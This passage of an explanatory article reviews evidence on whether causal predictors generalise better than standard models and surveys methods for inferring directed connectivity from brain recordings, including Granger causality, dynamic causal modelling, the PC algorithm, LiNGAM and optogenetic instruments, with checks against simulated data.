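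One of those assumptions is that the target's mechanism stays the same. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect this. Smaller classes, for example, may have improved learning in Tennessee but had a much smaller effect in California. Class size may causally affect learning in both states, but a model that has learned the size of the effect in one state will be wrong in the other.

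### Training for invariance

Some methods don't require anyone to name the causes. They use data from several populations to search for a predictor that works the same way in all of them. Researchers hope that such a predictor will rely on causes.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model with two parts. The first turns the inputs into features, and the second predicts the target from them. IRM searches for features for which the same second part is best in every training population. If a symptom is strong evidence of a disease in one hospital and weak evidence in another, the best predictor would give it a different weight in each, so IRM discourages its use.

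Risk extrapolation, or REx, instead penalises differences in error. If R₁, R₂ and so on are a model's errors in each training population, REx minimises

R₁ + R₂ + … + β · variance(R₁, R₂, …)

For example, a model with error rates of 10% and 30% in two hospitals has a sum of 0.40 and a variance of 0.01. Another model with an error rate of 22% in both has a sum of 0.44 and a variance of zero. REx selects the second model once β is above 4, although that model makes more errors in total. This is sensible if the uneven errors come from an unreliable correlation, but patients in the second hospital may be harder to diagnose. In that case REx lowers accuracy in the first hospital without removing an unreliable correlation.

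In the eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks that had enough training populations for these methods, neither IRM, REx nor three related methods ever improved on standard models trained with the arguably causal inputs. Their accuracy was often indistinguishable from that of one of the two causal sets (in three tasks for IRM and four for REx). Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features much like the hand-picked causes, or may just predict poorly. In the eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues reran with all inputs, IRM averaged 64.9% in the new population and REx 63.1%, against 77.0% for XGBoost and 73.3% for an ordinary neural network. Those averages are over five random settings of each method, which puts methods that need a well-chosen penalty at a disadvantage. Nastl and Hardt's comparison is fairer because they tuned the methods.

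Researchers had already seen this pattern with images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a shared test of seven image collections, because earlier studies had used different data, networks and ways of choosing settings. They found that standard training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, matched the best specialised methods when they implemented it carefully. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods on pictures of objects in four styles, from clip art to photographs, and lists an average accuracy of 60.6% for standard training, 59.5% for REx and 58.0% for IRM. A few methods without a causal motivation reached about 62%.

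### Inputs that stand in for missing causes

Inputs that are neither causes nor effects can help in a new population, though the reason is not obvious. When Nastl and Hardt removed such inputs one at a time, accuracy fell without some that reveal a lot about a person's circumstances. Marital status and employer-provided insurance helped to predict income, and the hospital's identity helped to predict sepsis. Hospitals treat groups of patients with different levels of risk.

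Reddy and colleagues turn this into a general explanation. They argue that populations typically differ in some unrecorded common cause of the inputs and the target. The relation between the recorded causes and the target then changes between populations, and inputs that reflect the unrecorded cause can partly correct for the change.

Take the arousal example from the previous section, in which unrecorded arousal, H, affects both a region's activity X₁ and the target Y. Now add a signal W, such as the size of the pupil, which reflects arousal but has no influence on Y:

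W := H + noise

The noise again has variance 1. The predictor trained on X₁ alone is still 1.5 · X₁, while one trained on both signals is (4 · X₁ + W)/3. If average arousal is higher by m in a new population, their errors are:

| m | X₁, the only recorded cause | X₁ and W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.33 |

Here the non-causal input helps more as the shift gets larger, the opposite of what one would expect from an unreliable correlation. Reddy and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in simulations with a hidden common cause, where adding signals of that cause reduced the error.

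Their evidence that hidden causes explain the real tasks is weaker. They estimated how much the eight data sets vary between populations, and found changes both in the inputs and in the relation of the inputs to the target. But changes in the target's own mechanism could also produce this pattern, for instance if states have different rules about who may receive food stamps. Some of the estimates also cannot be right. Knowing which population a person belongs to can give at most one bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome, yet seven of the eight estimates of this information are close to two bits.

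Nastl and Hardt offer a simpler explanation. If the new population contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both populations, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other. Boosted trees often come close to the best possible predictor on tables with few inputs, so causal knowledge would have little left to improve. Both explanations may be partly true, and neither gives a reason to discard inputs.

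### Do the tests contain harmful correlations?

Causal methods are meant to protect against correlations that mislead in the new population. If a benchmark contains few of these, a method that avoids them has little to gain. This may be the case when the models that are most accurate in the training population are also the most accurate in the new one, as happened with the three input sets in Nastl and Hardt's study. The extra correlations that models used from the larger sets were, on balance, still useful after the shift.

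*Spawrious* (2023) criticises the image benchmarks in DomainBed because, apart from one artificial data set, they change the style or source of the pictures but do not deliberately reverse a correlation that was present in training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise reports that older data sets covered only a narrow range of shifts by the measures of NICO++, a newer benchmark.

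The artificial exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are linked to their labels. In the usual version, colour agrees with the label in 90% of one group of images and 80% of another, but disagrees in 90% of a third. A model that relies entirely on colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that the same algorithms can look fragile or robust depending on which groups the benchmark includes. Adding a fourth group with 70% agreement left a large difference between typical and worst-case accuracy. When the fourth group instead had 80% disagreement, the difference mostly disappeared, because training could now include a group in which the colour rule fails.

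*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted misleading correlations in clinical records and reversed them in the test hospital. Specialised methods did significantly better than standard training only when the planted correlation was so extreme that standard models relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than a model trained on records without the planted correlation.

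So Nastl and Hardt's study cannot settle what happens under a severe shift. But if predicting from the causes alone did not work better in any of sixteen ordinary changes of region, school, insurance or ethnic group, there is little reason to expect it to work better in another ordinary change of population. Nastl and Hardt therefore place the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods, and ask them for real data sets where the methods succeed.

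They suggest two places to look, one of which is a model of death from pneumonia, built to identify patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that predicts low risk for patients with asthma would be dangerous if doctors used it to send them home. Restricting the inputs to causes would not solve this, since asthma is not an effect of dying. The model would have to include the treatment and predict what happens when the treatment changes.

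The other candidate comes from a hospital that replaced its records system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records of earlier years became much less accurate, but models that first grouped the measurements into clinical concepts stayed surprisingly accurate. Nastl and Hardt say this would support causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relations. The grouping could equally have helped by removing differences in how the two systems stored the same measurement.

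The more recent *CAFE* (2026) comes closer to showing a causal advantage on real data. Its system combines existing inputs into new ones, guided by an approximate causal structure. On US census data, the system kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance when the researchers moved it from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival system that constructs inputs from correlations did worse than a model given the raw inputs. This is evidence for using causal structure when constructing inputs, but it does not show that non-causal inputs should be removed, because the researchers did not compare the system with a model restricted to causes.

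### Antipsychotic treatment in five trials

A purely predictive model can also fail badly when no causal model is available to do better. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which people with schizophrenia would improve over four weeks of treatment. They used data from 1,513 patients with complete follow-up in five randomised trials comparing antipsychotic drugs with placebo. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers.

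The models had 217 inputs from before treatment, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment, together with terms that let the effect of treatment vary with a patient's other characteristics. The main outcome was remission by a standard definition. Chekroud and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a regression with penalties that shrink coefficients and set many of them to zero, and tested it in four ways:

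| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the drop from 0.72 to 0.54 had already occurred with new patients from the same trial. The population had not changed, so this part of the drop is due to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned patterns that held only in their training patients. Moving to another trial lowered the score by a further 0.06, which was most of its remaining margin above the chance level of 0.5.

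Training on four trials at once did not help, although it gave the models more patients and more variety. The pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with random forests, which can capture more complicated relations between inputs. Similarity between trials also helped little. The three successful transfers were all between trials of adults, but they did not consistently succeed when improvement was defined differently.

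The study did not compare these models with a causal model, so it cannot show whether they failed because they learned correlations instead of causes. Several features of the design make it doubtful that a causal model would have done much better. Every input dates from before the treatment period, so there were no effects of the outcome (anti-causal features) for a causal model to exclude. The trials also assigned treatment at random, so the average effect of the drug within each trial was already a causal quantity that the models could use.

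Chekroud and colleagues consider three explanations for the failure, each of which would also be a problem for a causal predictor. First, the trials may not have recorded what matters most, such as patients' social circumstances, in which case a causal predictor would lack important causes too. Second, patients may differ so much between trials that a model has to predict for people unlike any in its training data. Knowing the right causes does not tell us the shape of their effects outside the observed range. Third, the outcome may depend on the setting itself, through subtle differences in recruitment or treatment, so that the equation for remission changes from trial to trial.

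A causal predictor would have an advantage if the elastic net had relied on non-causal inputs that correlate with remission in one trial but not in the next. To test this, researchers could fit a second model to the same four trials, using only plausible causes of remission, and compare how well the two models predict the fifth. If the second model also scored about 0.54, it would be more likely that the inputs omit important causes or that the causes act differently across trials.

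## How causal structure is inferred from brain recordings

Nastl and Hardt could sort the inputs for diabetes by hand because doctors already know much about its causes. Nobody can do that for sixty electrodes on a scalp, so neuroscientists try to infer the causes from the recordings. But recordings of an undisturbed brain can't distinguish models A and B in the first section, which disagree about the direction of an arrow and fit any such recording equally well. Each of the following methods therefore adds something to the recordings, and we can trust the arrows it infers only as far as we trust that addition.

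| Method | Data | What it adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | Time series | Causes come before effects, and no relevant signal is missing | Which signals help to forecast which |
| Dynamic causal modelling | Time series and known stimuli | A biophysical model, candidate networks and prior beliefs | The best-supported candidate and its connection strengths |
| PC algorithm | Samples of several signals | Independence means no link; no hidden common causes or loops | A network in which some links may lack a direction |
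| LiNGAM | Samples of several signals | Linear effects, non-Gaussian noise, no hidden common causes | A network with all its arrows |
| Invariant causal prediction | Data from several environments | The environments do not act on the target directly | Some of the target's causes, or none |
| Instrumental variables | An outside source of random variation | It reaches the target only through one signal | The size of one effect |

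Most methods for inferring causal structure from brain recordings try to estimate effective connectivity, the directed influence of one neural population on another. Functional connectivity is only the statistical dependence between two signals.

### Forecasts and candidate networks

Granger causality, which comes from the economist Clive Granger, relies on timing. To check for an influence of signal X on signal Y, one fits two regressions. The first forecasts Y from its own past, and the second also uses the past of X:

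Y_t = Σ a_k · Y_{t−k} + e_t

Y_t = Σ a′_k · Y_{t−k} + Σ c_k · X_{t−k} + e′_t

The usual measure of X's influence on another signal is ln(variance of e / variance of e′), where e and e′ are the errors of regressions that forecast that signal without and with the past of X. The measure is zero if the past of X does not improve the forecast. Repeating this for every ordered pair of signals, with the past of all other recorded signals included in both regressions, gives a directed network.

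Granger's own definition was more demanding. As Weichwald and Peters point out, it compares a forecast that uses all the information in the universe with one that uses everything except the past of X. Real recordings omit most neurons, and this can produce false arrows. Suppose an unrecorded region H is active at random, with variance 1, and drives X after one time step and Y after two:

X_t := H_{t−1} + noise

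Y_t := H_{t−2} + noise

With noise of variance 1, Y's past does not help forecast Y, and the forecast error has a variance of 2. Adding X's past lowers that variance to 1.5, because X has already responded to the burst of activity in H that Y responds to later. The method therefore indicates that X influences Y, although silencing X would not change Y. *Identification of interacting neural populations* (2023), a review of statistical methods, calls Granger causality predictive and says it is not evidence of causation unless there is reason to think confounding is highly improbable.

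Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) adds another problem because it measures blood flow, which takes seconds to respond to neural activity, with a delay that differs between regions. If blood flow responds a second faster in region X than in region Y, the signal from X can come first even when Y drives X. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression* (2025) lists this among the limits of Granger analysis, along with its assumptions that influences are linear and do not change over time.

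Dynamic causal modelling deals with the blood flow explicitly. In a common form, it describes the neural activity z of a few regions and the resulting recording as

dz/dt = (K + u · L) · z + c · u

recording = g(z) + noise

Here u is the stimulus or task, which the experimenter controls. K contains the connections between regions, L the changes that the task makes to them, and c the places where the stimulus enters. The function g converts neural activity into the expected blood-flow signal. The researcher draws up several candidate networks that differ in which connections exist, and gives each a prior distribution over the connection strengths. The software then calculates the evidence for each network:

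p(data | network) = ∫ p(data | strengths, network) · p(strengths | network) d(strengths)

Model evidence is a candidate network's fit averaged over all the connection strengths that the prior allows, so a network with unnecessary connections scores lower. The output is the network with the most evidence and estimates of its connection strengths. Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011) argue in *Effective connectivity* that discovering directed influences depends critically on models of this kind, with biophysical equations, priors and identifiability checks.

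The priors can also determine which model is chosen when the data cannot distinguish between them. For models A and B, given enough data, the ratio of the evidence depends only on the priors. Real applications have more information for telling models apart, including known stimuli and the course of activity over time. Still, Weichwald and Peters note that anyone who disputes the prior will dispute the result, and that a simulation study has raised doubts about how reliably the method picks the right network. The method also cannot pick a network that researchers did not include among the candidates.

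Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, regard the two methods as complementary because Granger causality detects directed dependence, while dynamic causal modelling identifies a model of the influences behind it. Granger causality could, for instance, supply the candidate networks for dynamic causal modelling. According to *Construction of functional brain connectivity networks from fMRI data* (2020), very few studies have tried this.

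### Deleting links and orienting the rest

The PC algorithm does not need timing. It works from conditional independence, which means that one signal contains no further information about another once a third is known. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Join every pair of signals by a link.
2. Delete the link between two signals if they are independent, either outright or given some set of other signals.
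3. Wherever X and Z both link to Y but not to each other, check whether Y was in the set that made X and Z independent. If it was not, point both arrows at Y. Then add any further arrows needed to avoid a loop or another such meeting of arrows.

The third step works because common effects produce a different statistical pattern from common causes. If two unconnected regions, X and Z, both excite a third region, Y, then the activity of X and Z is independent overall. But on trials when Y is very active, low activity in X makes it likely that Z was active. So if X and Z are independent overall but become dependent once Y is taken into account, Y must be their common effect.

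If X and Z are correlated but become independent given Y, then X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all remain possible, so the algorithm leaves both links without arrows. An extension, FCI, allows for unrecorded common causes but leaves even more undecided.

Deleting links also requires an assumption called faithfulness, that signals are independent only when the network's structure makes them so. A brain could easily violate this assumption. For example, one region may excite a second region directly while also exciting inhibitory cells that suppress it. If the two effects cancel, the regions' signals are uncorrelated and the algorithm deletes a real connection.

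By contrast, noisy measurement preserves false links. In the chain X → Y → Z, with every coefficient and noise variance equal to 1, the correlation between X and Z given Y is zero. If the equipment adds noise of variance 1 to the recording of Y, this correlation becomes 0.32, and a test on a few hundred trials would wrongly indicate a direct link between X and Z. Weichwald and Peters list smeared, indirect measurements among the reasons this approach is hard to use directly in cognitive neuroscience.

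Experimenters can make the task easier by presenting stimuli at random, since a random stimulus cannot be an effect of brain activity. Grosse-Wentrup, Janzing and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of causal relations in neuroimaging data with latent confounders*, use this to test whether one brain signal, x, influences another, y. They require that

- the stimulus and x are dependent,
- the stimulus and y are dependent, and
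- the stimulus and y are independent given x.

If faithfulness holds, the third condition means that every path from the stimulus to y runs through x, so x must influence y. A hidden common cause of x and y would break the third condition, so it cannot produce a false positive, but it would also hide a real influence of x on y.

In simulations with at least 30 trials per stimulus and suitable thresholds, the method wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 2% of runs. It detected most real influences only when correlations were strong. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues then applied it to three volunteers who had learned to raise or lower fast brain rhythms in the right parietal cortex on instruction. They concluded that these rhythms influence those in the medial prefrontal cortex, which agrees with earlier experiments using magnetic stimulation. The conclusion depends on finding no dependence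 between instruction and prefrontal activity once the parietal rhythms are accounted for, and 60 trials per session could be too few to detect a weak dependence.

### Using the shape of the noise

Models A and B are indistinguishable only because their noise is Gaussian. Take model A, in which region 2 drives region 1 through Z₁ := Z₂ + N₁, but let Z₂ and N₁ each be +1 or −1 at random. The variances and the covariance stay the same. Subtracting the true cause Z₂ from Z₁ leaves N₁, which is +1 or −1 equally often whatever Z₂ was. In the wrong direction, the best linear prediction of Z₂ is Z₁/2, and the remainder depends on Z₁:

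| Z₁ | Possible remainders Z₂ − Z₁/2 |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 or +1 |
| 2 | 0 |

The remainder is uncorrelated with Z₁ but still depends on it, so it cannot be separate noise, and region 1 cannot be the sole driver of region 2. If the noise were Gaussian, the remainder would be independent whichever region was treated as the driver.

LiNGAM, short for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model", extends this to many signals. It writes the network as X := B · X + S, where B contains the connection strengths and S the independent noise terms. Rearranging gives

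X = (I − B)⁻¹ · S

where I is the identity matrix. The recordings are thus mixtures of independent sources, and independent component analysis (ICA) can unmix them. ICA searches for the combinations of signals that are as independent of one another as possible, and so recovers I − B, except for the order and scale of its rows. The assumption that the network has no loops fixes these too, and all the arrows follow.

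Ordinary ICA does not allow for hidden common causes. Brain recordings may also be nearly Gaussian, since each combines the activity of many cells and sums of many varying quantities tend towards a Gaussian shape. Pfister, Weichwald and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise*, address both problems with a method called coroICA. They model the recordings as

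X = M · S + H

in which the mixing matrix M is the same for everyone and H is confounding noise. H may correlate across electrodes and differ between people, but its covariances must stay constant within each person's recording. The sources S, by contrast, must vary in strength over time, and they may be Gaussian.

Suppose two electrodes each record their own source and both pick up a steady hum with variance 1. In one stretch of the recording each source has variance 1, and in the next the first source's variance rises to 3. The covariance between the electrodes is 1 in both stretches. Subtracting one stretch's covariance matrix from the other's removes the hum and leaves only the change in the first source. CoroICA calculates many such differences and finds the single unmixing matrix that makes them all as close to diagonal as possible.

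Pfister and colleagues tested coroICA on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. In one data set, eight people shifted their attention to one of six directions without moving their eyes. As the number of training subjects grew, the components from coroICA became more stable in people left out of training, while those from standard ICA methods showed no clear improvement. CoroICA's advantage in identifying the direction of attention in new people also grew with more training subjects. This is evidence that coroICA finds components that carry over between people, but the test did not include a causal network with known arrows.

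Estimates of causal effects can depend heavily on the version of ICA. Pfister and colleagues used 800,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to estimate how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the climate. The three versions they tried gave highly variable estimates, which also changed with the number of past time steps in the model.

### Intersecting the invariant sets

Invariant causal prediction aims more narrowly to find the direct causes of one target. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use data from several environments. For every possible set of inputs, they test whether the target's relation to those inputs is the same in all environments. In the simplest version, they fit one regression to the pooled data and check whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. They then keep only the inputs that appear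 in every set that passes.

As an example, take the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ with all noise variances equal to 1, recorded on two days. On the second day the average of X₁ is higher by 3, and the link from Y to X₂ is twice as strong:

| Inputs | Best prediction of Y, day 1 | Best prediction of Y, day 2 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | No |
| X₁ | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | error 0.67 | error 0.22 | No |
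| X₁ and X₂ | (X₁ + X₂)/2, error 0.5 | (X₁ + 2X₂)/5, error 0.2 | No |

Only the set containing X₁ alone passes, so the method returns X₁, the true cause. If X₁ had been the same on both days, Y would have been too, so the empty set would also have passed and the method would have returned nothing. It also returns nothing from a single environment, because every relation is then trivially the same.

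If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, the method guarantees that

P(every input returned is a true cause) ≥ 1 − α

The set of all true causes is itself invariant, so it passes the test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection of all passing sets can contain only true causes, though it may miss some. The method does not require knowing what differs between the environments, but it does assume that they leave the target's own mechanism unchanged and that no unrecorded variable confounds the target with its causes. The number of sets to test also doubles with each input, so 20 brain regions give more than a million.

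The sites in a multi-site imaging study could serve as environments, but Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025) explain in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* that sites also differ in their scanners and procedures, which affect the measurements directly. A new scanner can change the recorded values of the target or its causes without any change in the brain, so even the right set of causes may fail the test. The sites may also recruit people of different ages. Removing all differences between a site in a university town and one in a retirement community would then remove some effects of age along with those of the scanner.

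Feedback also makes causal structure hard to infer, because connected brain regions often influence each other in both directions. The PC algorithm and the original LiNGAM assume there are no loops, and invariant causal prediction assumes that none pass through the target. With fast recordings, one can avoid loops by treating each region at each moment as a separate variable, so that X now affects Y a little later, which then affects X later still. This does not work for fMRI, because activity can go back and forth several times in the second or so between images. Pfister and colleagues note that methods based on ICA can allow loops if the feedback dies out.

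### Random stimulation as an instrument

An instrumental variable is a source of variation from outside the system that changes one signal and affects the target only through that signal. Let X record whether one neuron fires, and Y whether another neuron fires just afterwards. The rest of the brain affects both, so their correlation does not reveal the influence of X on Y. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the first neuron at random times. Let ΔX be the average of X with stimulation minus its average without, and let ΔY be the same difference for Y. The effect of X on Y is

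β = ΔY / ΔX

For example, stimulation might raise the first neuron's chance of firing from 20% to 30%, and the second neuron's from 10% to 12%. Dividing the second increase by the first gives an effect of 0.2, so each extra spike in the first neuron makes the second 20 percentage points more likely to fire. The state of the rest of the brain cancels out because it is the same on average with and without stimulation.

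For this to work, the instrument must affect X, have no other route to Y and share no causes with Y. The formula also needs an assumption about how the effect varies, such as that it is linear. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* why ordinary optogenetic stimulation fails the second condition. Light from an optical fibre reaches many neurons at once, and any of them might have made the second neuron fire. The light weakens with distance, but there are more neurons farther away, and the electrical current in each falls more slowly than the light does. By their calculation, total activation is greater 0.5 mm from the fibre than 0.1 mm from it.

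One solution is to use the moments when a neuron cannot respond. For a few milliseconds after each spike, a neuron is refractory, meaning no stimulus can make it fire again. If a flash of light arrives then, this neuron stays silent while the others respond as usual. Comparing these flashes with the rest isolates the neuron's own contribution, provided the timing of its last spike was effectively random.

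Suppose the light reaches neurons A and B, and only B drives a third neuron, C. When B is able to respond, it fires on 80% of flashes, and C fires on 30%. When B is refractory, C fires on only 14%. The estimated effect of B on C is then

(0.30 − 0.14) / (0.80 − 0) = 0.2

When A is refractory, B still responds and C still fires on 30% of flashes, so the estimated effect of A on C is zero. An ordinary correlation would link C to both A and B, because the light makes A and B fire together.

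However, spike timing is not perfectly random. A neuron is more likely to have just fired when the whole network is highly active, and C is also more active then. Lepperød and colleagues therefore subtract the activity just before the response, a correction that economists call difference in differences.

In a simulation of the three-neuron circuit, the combined method gave the right answer for both A and B, while correlation and ordinary regression produced a false connection from A. In simulated networks of up to a few hundred neurons, the combined method also estimated excitatory connections better than the simpler methods. Its errors grew when the neurons shared a strong excitatory input or when the light reached more of them. For inhibitory connections, an ordinary regression with the same correction did better, perhaps because an inhibitory neuron can only prevent a spike that was about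 to happen.

The method needs about a million flashes for its estimates to settle, which would take about 14 hours at the simulated rate of roughly one every 50 milliseconds. Lepperød and colleagues think the method suits small or sparsely connected systems, or experiments that stimulate only about ten neurons, better than densely stimulated mammalian cortex. They knew of no suitable recordings with known connections, so they could test it only on simulated data. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) also proposes using optogenetic stimulation as an instrument, and using the fly's wiring diagram to reduce the data needed.

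The estimated effect also includes indirect effects. If B excites C both directly and through a fourth neuron, β combines the two. β can therefore change when the fourth neuron becomes less active, even if the synapse between B and C stays the same. An estimate that is correct in one state of the network may be wrong in another.

### When a signal is a sum

All these methods start from a list of variables, which in neuroscience is partly arbitrary. Each volume element in an fMRI image reflects the activity of thousands of neurons, and researchers usually average many elements into a region. Weichwald and Peters show that combining signals this way can destroy invariance even if the recording includes every cause.

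In their example, two brain signals affect the target, and the environment E, which might be the time of day, affects both signals but not the target itself:

X₂ := E + noise

X₁ := X₂ + E + noise

Y := a · X₁ + b · X₂ + noise

With both signals recorded, the relation of Y to X₁ and X₂ is the same at every time of day. Now suppose the equipment records only the sum X₁ + X₂. If the noise variances are all 1, the best prediction of Y within an environment works out as

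(3a + 2b)/5 · (X₁ + X₂) + (a − b)/5 · E

The last term is zero only if a equals b. Otherwise the same total activity predicts a different Y at different times of day, because E changes how the total divides between the two signals. If X₁ slows reactions (a = 1) and X₂ speeds them up (b = −1), changing E from 0 to 5 shifts the predicted Y by 2. A model fitted in the morning would then be off by 2, on average, in the evening.

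The effect on Y of raising the sum also depends on which variable is stimulated. Stimulation that raises the sum by 1 changes Y by a if it acts on X₁ alone and by b if it acts on X₂ alone (assuming X₁ does not respond). Weichwald and Peters compare this with old disputes over whether cholesterol is harmful. Total cholesterol combines two kinds of lipoprotein with opposite effects on the risk of heart disease, and a diet may change either.

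Coarser variables can generalise better than finer ones. If a function sits mainly in the left hemisphere in some people and in the right in others, an average over both sides may generalise to new people better than a measurement of the left side alone. Weichwald and Peters suggest using invariance as a guide: if the relation between a region's activity and behaviour varies between subjects, the region's boundaries may be wrong. But the relation could also vary because the model omits a cause, or because brain activity leads to behaviour differently in different people.

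### A trial with 120 pipelines

Weichwald and Peters tried out this advice on EEG recordings of nine people who imagined one of four movements. They built 120 pipelines to identify the imagined movement, combining six ways of extracting signals (two of them based on coroICA), four frequency bands and five versions of a linear classifier. They fitted the pipelines to recordings from the first five people and kept the other four people's for the final test.

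The study compared three ways of choosing a pipeline from the training data. Leave-one-subject-out validation fits each pipeline to data from four of the five people, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each person has been left out once. The other two set aside random blocks of trials or single trials, so they test each pipeline on people whose other trials were used to fit it.

Leave-one-subject-out validation came closest to the pipelines' actual ranking on the four new people, and its top-ranked pipelines were slightly more accurate on them than those the other two methods ranked highest. It also overestimated accuracy on new people by less. The top choices of all three methods did better than the 25% expected from guessing. However, the advantage of leave-one-subject-out validation was small and comes from one data set with four test subjects.

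The trial supports using invariance as a filter, because screening for models that failed on a left-out person helped to find pipelines that worked on new people. If people differ in ways that leave the target's mechanism intact, a model containing all the target's causes should work equally well in each of them. Researchers can therefore reject a model that fails on a left-out person, at least as a complete causal model, without stimulating anyone's brain.

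A model can pass the filter without being causal. In the skin-cancer example, an invariant set included a symptom with a stable link to the disease, and EEG signals can be stable in the same way. The target here was the movement each person was told to imagine, and the instruction came before the brain activity. The signals were therefore presumably effects of the target, and the best pipelines generalised by relying on these anti-causal features. Leave-one-subject-out scores depend on accuracy as well as stability, so a pipeline could also rank highly just because it removed noise better. To test whether any of these signals has a causal role in imagining a movement, researchers would have to alter the signal and measure what changes.

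## How well inferred connections match known ones

To check an inferred connection, researchers need either a system whose connections they already know or an experiment that stimulates one part of a brain and measures the rest. Nobody knows all the directed influences between regions of the human brain, so most checks use simulated recordings. In these simulations, methods usually detect a connection more reliably than they identify its direction, and their accuracy depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches the methods' assumptions.

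### Twenty-eight simulated settings

In the best-known comparison, *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (2011) simulated fMRI recordings in 28 settings that varied in the network, the experiment and the flaws in the data. The networks had 5 to 50 regions, and each setting had 50 simulated people. The typical recording was a ten-minute session with one image every three seconds, or 200 images per person, according to *Learning Effective Connectivity Network Structure from fMRI Data*, which reuses the simulations. The data are public on FMRIB's *NetSim* web page, and researchers still use them as a standard test.

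Several methods detected connections well when the data were good. One was partial correlation, which measures the correlation that remains between two signals after accounting for all the others, but doesn't give a direction. Directions were harder to find. Patel's τ, which compares how often each region is active when the other one is, was reasonably successful, but methods based on timing, such as Granger causality, did very poorly. Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, write that most methods struggled to beat chance, even though the networks were sparse and the noise was low compared with real recordings.

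Methods based on timing did poorly even in a simulation that favoured them. According to *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, Smith and colleagues set the average delay between connected regions to about 50 milliseconds, near the upper end of real delays, to give these methods their best realistic chance. But that is still a sixtieth of the time between images. In real recordings, the order of the signals may also depend on the blood supply, as the title of *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* suggests.

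The most damaging flaw that Smith and colleagues added was drawing the regions in the wrong places, so that one signal mixed the activity of several true regions. They therefore advise great caution with results based on standard anatomical atlases. The previous section gave a reason to expect this damage, since adding two signals can destroy a stable relation to the target.

Dynamic causal modelling can look much better in simulations. In *Network discovery with DCM*, it picked the correct network in all 200 simulated cases. However, the data came from the same kind of equations that the method fits, so the test did not include the errors that arise when a brain follows different equations. Smith and colleagues also generated their data with dynamic causal modelling's equations, and Bielczyk and colleagues conclude that these data cannot be used to compare it fairly with other methods.

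Rankings of methods on the same data can also change with the methods compared and the scoring. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* compares a new method with Patel's τ on one of the 50-region settings, using the AUC as the score. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. The new method scored 0.95, while Patel's τ, which was the best at finding the direction of connections in the original study, scored 0.55.

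### Complete recordings and a microprocessor

Recording every neuron directly would not necessarily remove these problems. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, gave sophisticated methods unlimited data from every cell in simulated networks. The methods still tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

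Das and Fiete trace the error to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model that the method fits. If the model were exactly right, the method could attribute a neuron's activity to its real inputs and ignore neurons that merely fire at the same time. When the model is slightly wrong, those correlated neurons help compensate for the misfit, so the method infers false connections from them. More data does not remove this bias, and any model of a real brain will be somewhat mismatched. Das and Fiete suggest that pushing the circuit far from its usual state by suppressing its activity might reduce the error.

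In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to a simulated chip from early home computers. Engineers know how every part of this chip works, and Jonas and Kording could record every transistor while it ran three video games. Granger causality analysis of the chip's main parts showed some connections that matched real interactions, but the inferred connections did not reveal how the chip processes information.

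They also disabled transistors one at a time. Some were essential for only one of the three games. A transistor takes part in simple operations that any program may use, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that these were specialised for that game. The measured effects were causal but specific to one program, which shows that interventions can give correct results that fail to generalise to a new task.

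### Newer methods, mostly in simulation

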